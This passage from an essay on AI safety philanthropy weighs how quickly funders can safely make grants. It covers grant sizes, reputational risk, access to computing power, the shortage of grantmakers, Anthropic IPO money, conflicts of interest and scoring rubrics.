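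Small experiments rarely do either. BlueDot's grants averaged about $7,200 by November 2026, while the leading AI companies spend billions of dollars on computing. Those companies will seldom learn anything from an experiment costing a few thousand dollars that they would not have found soon anyway. But a cheap project can still be dangerous, especially in biosecurity, which BlueDot also funds, because a short paper could describe a harmful method.

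Suppose a funder makes 1,000 small grants and half of them succeed, each producing a benefit of *B*. If one of the 1,000 does harm worth 100*B*, the programme's net benefit is still 400*B*. If that grant does harm worth 500*B*, the net benefit is zero. Slowing down all 1,000 decisions to guard against this would be wasteful. The funder could instead ask applicants whether they plan to use dangerous methods, and have a specialist review the few applications where the answer is yes or the plans suggest it.

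Slow review does not reliably protect a funder's reputation either. The Survival and Flourishing Fund closed applications for its main 2026 round on 22 April and published its recommendations on 30 September. Three days later it withdrew one because it had learned of public statements by the recipient that it found objectionable. It had not come across them in more than five months of review. The fund had already paid the same person a quick grant, which shows that a fast payment is hard to take back. It has also asked nine outside organisations for non-binding opinions on 30 to 35 proposals whose benefits and harms were disputed.

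Political opponents may use remarks that are many years old. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) reports that a former White House official publicised a 2010 blog post in which Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, compared the value of saving adults and infants. A funder cannot search every applicant's past for such remarks, but it can do so for people who will speak to legislators for the field.

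On the fourth condition, most small technical experiments pass. Work on dangerous methods does not, and neither does prominent political work.

### Payroll, computing power and access to models

Many AI safety researchers work outside universities and need a fiscal sponsor, such as Manifund, to hold the money and pay them. Grants to these researchers can be legally awkward, as the Long-Term Future Fund found. Some funders avoid the problem by excluding people without an institution. The AI training company Mercor has committed $5 million to safety research, but Manifund notes that the awards go only to researchers' institutions in the United States or Britain.

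Experiments on language models usually involve no patients, so AI safety researchers seldom have to wait for the kind of ethics board that held up American drug trials in 2020. But there may be nobody else to check a project for danger, so the funder has to do it.

Access to computing power can take longer to arrange than the grant. A researcher can rent enough processors for a small study within minutes, but a large study may need a special arrangement. When Braun switched from toy models to real ones, experiments that had taken under an hour began to take more than three. In October 2026, the chip maker Nvidia committed computing worth $250 million over five years to British research on the safety and security of AI agents, a large sum for the field, though it will help only the researchers who receive a share.

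AI companies decide who can test their unreleased models. Apollo tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic before release because the companies agreed to it. A researcher without such an agreement could get a grant in two days and still be unable to begin testing.

The fifth condition therefore holds for studies of public models if a fiscal sponsor can pay the researcher, but it often fails for work inside AI companies.

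### The shortage of grantmakers

Coefficient's grantmakers regularly report that staff time limits how much they give, and 80,000 Hours heard the same from other large funders. Muehlhauser said hiring one fewer grantmaker usually means leaving millions of dollars unspent for another year. He expected a new grantmaker to direct more than $30 million in the first year, and possibly more than $100 million.

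These claims come from people who were trying to recruit, and Coefficient is the main funder of 80,000 Hours, which disclosed this. But the workload was heavy. Mendel reports that Coefficient's technical team made $40 million in grants in 2024 and was on course for over $140 million in 2025, with three people investigating them. If each worked 1,700 hours a year, they would grant about $27,000 an hour at the 2025 rate. On that average, a person who spent an hour on a $10,000 request could have granted more than twice as much elsewhere in the same time.

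Large funders therefore have good reason to leave small grants to someone else. In September 2026 Coefficient handed its career-change programme to BlueDot, along with money to run it.

Mendel also offers some evidence that more staff would find more good projects. The technical team tripled in a year and roughly tripled its grants, and its members thought the average value per dollar had stayed about the same. They were judging their own choices, mostly before the grants had produced results. Still, if the best projects had already had enough money, the team should have noticed a decline in value per dollar.

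The shortage may have eased since then. By autumn 2026 Coefficient had 43 people on AI-focused grant teams, and in mid-October it was advertising no vacancies. It may have filled its posts or found too few people who met its hiring standard. In 2025 Mendel expected to lower that standard slightly but feared the long-term effects of lowering it much further.

AI safety funders increasingly rely on part-time judges, as Fast Grants did. About 40 people can approve quick grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and each has a budget of $400,000 to $500,000. Lightcone Commons had confirmed 15 part-time evaluators by November 2026, and it invites some people to make immediate grants that are repaid from the next round. Mendel's reader suggested candidates to become grantmakers, many of whom would not give up research but would have liked a budget for regranting.

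AI safety meets the sixth condition for small grants, because it has enough trusted people to judge them part-time, but it does not have enough to investigate hundreds of new organisations that each ask for millions.

### Money for the next stage

Successful projects can already get much larger grants. In September 2026 Coefficient began looking for founders of new AI safety organisations, offering $200,000 to $2 million to start, up to $20 million for the next stage and $200 million or more to expand. Apollo received $335,000 from Manifund's regrantors in 2023, soon after receiving $2 million from larger funders, and later grew fivefold.

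Anthropic's stock market listing could add much more funding. The company sold shares at $83 on 18 November 2026, which valued it at about $1.5 trillion. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) describes three sources of charitable money, all of which depend on the share price.

| Source | Approximate value | When the money could move | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | $74 billion | No timetable | Anthropic |
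| Employees' pledged shares and the company's matching gifts | $70 billion | Mostly from spring 2027 | Employees |
| The seven founders' pledges | $112 billion | Partly around May 2027, the rest by November 2027 | The founders |

The founders have promised to give away 80 per cent of their shares, but the pledges are voluntary and revocable, according to the company's filing. The first two values use the closing price on 23 November, $87.64, and the third uses the listing price. The stock closed at $97.17 on its first day and lost nearly a tenth of its value over the next two sessions.

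Much of this money may never go to AI safety. Anthropic has named AI's effects on jobs as one possible use of its Public Benefit Fund and has ruled out lobbying. Olson reports that the company will keep much of its AI safety research in-house. Employees may prefer to give to global health or animal welfare. Nan Ransohoff of Stripe estimated that the leading American AI companies could add at least $37 billion a year to philanthropy of all kinds (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). Giving 5 per cent of that to AI safety would double the field's expected 2026 funding.

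Restrictions on selling also delay the money. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) lists four dates between 15 December and 2 February on which holders may start to sell about 1.3 billion shares. That is less than a tenth of the 15.5 billion restricted shares, and much of it may belong to investors with no charitable plans. Pollard reports that many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring. Even then, they may put the money in donor-advised funds, which hold donations until the donor chooses a charity and do not have to pay out a minimum each year.

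A researcher who receives a six-month grant in December 2026 will therefore run out of money in June, perhaps only weeks after most employees can sell their shares. Existing funders could cover the gap with bridge grants. AI safety meets the seventh condition better than most fields would. But a fall in AI shares could hit many of the later funders at once, and Stan points out that independent scrutiny of AI companies increasingly depends on the companies' value.

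### A field where people know one another

In AI safety, the same people often act as funder, reviewer and recipient. *Manifund 2025 Regrants* listed Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo among the new regrantors, two years after earlier regrantors had supported Apollo. Others on the 2025 list came from Google DeepMind and Longview. Lowe Lundin runs the Transformative AI Fund and evaluates projects for Lightcone Commons. JueYan Zhang runs the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund and advises Schmidt Sciences on its AI safety programme.

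These connections make quick decisions possible. Someone who has worked with an applicant can judge them in minutes, perhaps better than a stranger could in a week. But several recommendations may come from the same few people. Lyptus Research, the group in Sydney that received bridge funding through Manifund, now has $150,000 from a single regrantor, Joel Becker. Colleagues heavily influenced Becker's opinion of the group, according to the explanation published on Manifund. Becker was unusually open about this, so other funders can see that they should not count those colleagues' approval twice.

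Outsiders have worried about this for years. In *Could the Fund managers explain how they manage conflicts of interest*, a 2019 discussion, a manager of the Long-Term Future Fund said they expected to have a more formal conflict-of-interest policy by the next grant round. A reader had noticed that most of the independent researchers the fund supported had little or no online presence. The managers may have had good private reasons for choosing them, but nobody else could assess those reasons.

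Funders' shares in AI companies create a different conflict of interest. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, and the OpenAI Foundation owns about 26 per cent of OpenAI. A researcher may hesitate to criticise one of these companies if its shareholders pay for much of the field, even if no funder complains. Pollard reports that Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic stake to a non-profit in 2025 to avoid profiting from it. Coefficient gives the shares it acquires in AI and biosecurity companies to the Against Malaria Foundation by default. Astralis goes further and takes no money from the major AI companies or their employees.

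Critics of informal grantmaking want funders to use written scoring rubrics. A funder would publish its criteria, how many points each is worth and what an applicant must show to earn them. It would then average the scores of independent judges. Some American programmes for homeless people work this way. A charity might earn up to eight points for providing as many flats as it promised, and up to three for enrolling clients in health insurance. A judge who wanted to help a friend would have to give a false score, which is harder to excuse than a vague recommendation. The funder could still overrule the scores if it explained why in writing.

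Mendel gives a good example of what a rubric could miss. The researcher Jason Gross asked for $10,000 of computing time for an experiment. Mendel spoke to Gross several times, encouraged a bigger plan and eventually gave Gross and Rajashree Agrawal $1 million. They founded Theorem, a company that develops ways to prove that software does what it should. A judge with a rubric would probably have scored the $10,000 request as written. But Mendel chose this example because it went well, and a grantmaker with the same freedom could turn a friend's weak request into an expensive failure.

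Rubrics also work best when the results are easy to count. Anyone can check how many flats a charity has provided, but Braun notes that ambitious AI safety research often has no good short-term milestones. Awarding points for milestones would push applicants towards less ambitious projects.

The two methods suit different grants. For small experiments, a funder could score applications on a few simple questions, such as whether the work has started and what the money would buy, without slowing down. For larger grants that depend on one person's judgement, it could publish who made the decision, how they know the recipient and what they expect to happen. Writing this down would take an hour or two, and outsiders could later compare it with what happened.

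### Experiments, new organisations and advocacy

The conditions point to different speeds for different kinds of work.

| | Small technical experiments | New organisations | Policy advocacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of waiting | Moderate | High if the founders have other offers | High before a vote, otherwise lower |
| Ready to start | Often | Usually have to hire first | Yes, if the group already exists |
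| What a quick review misses | Little that matters | How the founders manage people | Political judgement and past statements |
| Harm if it goes wrong | Usually small | Moderate | Potentially large for the whole field |
| Reasonable time to decide | Days | About a month, starting with a small grant | Days for groups already checked, weeks for others |

Among AI safety projects, small experiments on public models are the most similar to the laboratory work that Fast Grants supported. BlueDot already decides on grants of up to $20,000 in five days on average, and the main improvement would be to follow up on the results. Experiments that involve dangerous methods need a specialist's opinion first.

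A new organisation has to find staff, a board and often an office, so a two-day grant decision saves it little time. But its founders need to know soon whether to turn down other jobs. A quick first grant can pay them for a few months while the funder talks to their former colleagues and sees how they work. BlueDot's Seed Grants are similar, providing $20,000 to $200,000 for 6 to 12 months, with a decision in about four weeks and introductions to larger funders.

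Advocacy needs speed most when a mistake would do the most damage. 80,000 Hours says philanthropic money supported the campaign that stopped a proposed moratorium on American states' AI laws. A group fighting such a proposal cannot wait three months for a funding decision, but a careless message could lose votes and discredit its allies. Funders can do most of the checking before a bill appears, by vetting advocacy groups and agreeing what each may spend at short notice. They also need lawyers who know which donors may legally pay for lobbying. A funder that starts this work a week before a vote will have to either act too late or back people it hardly knows.
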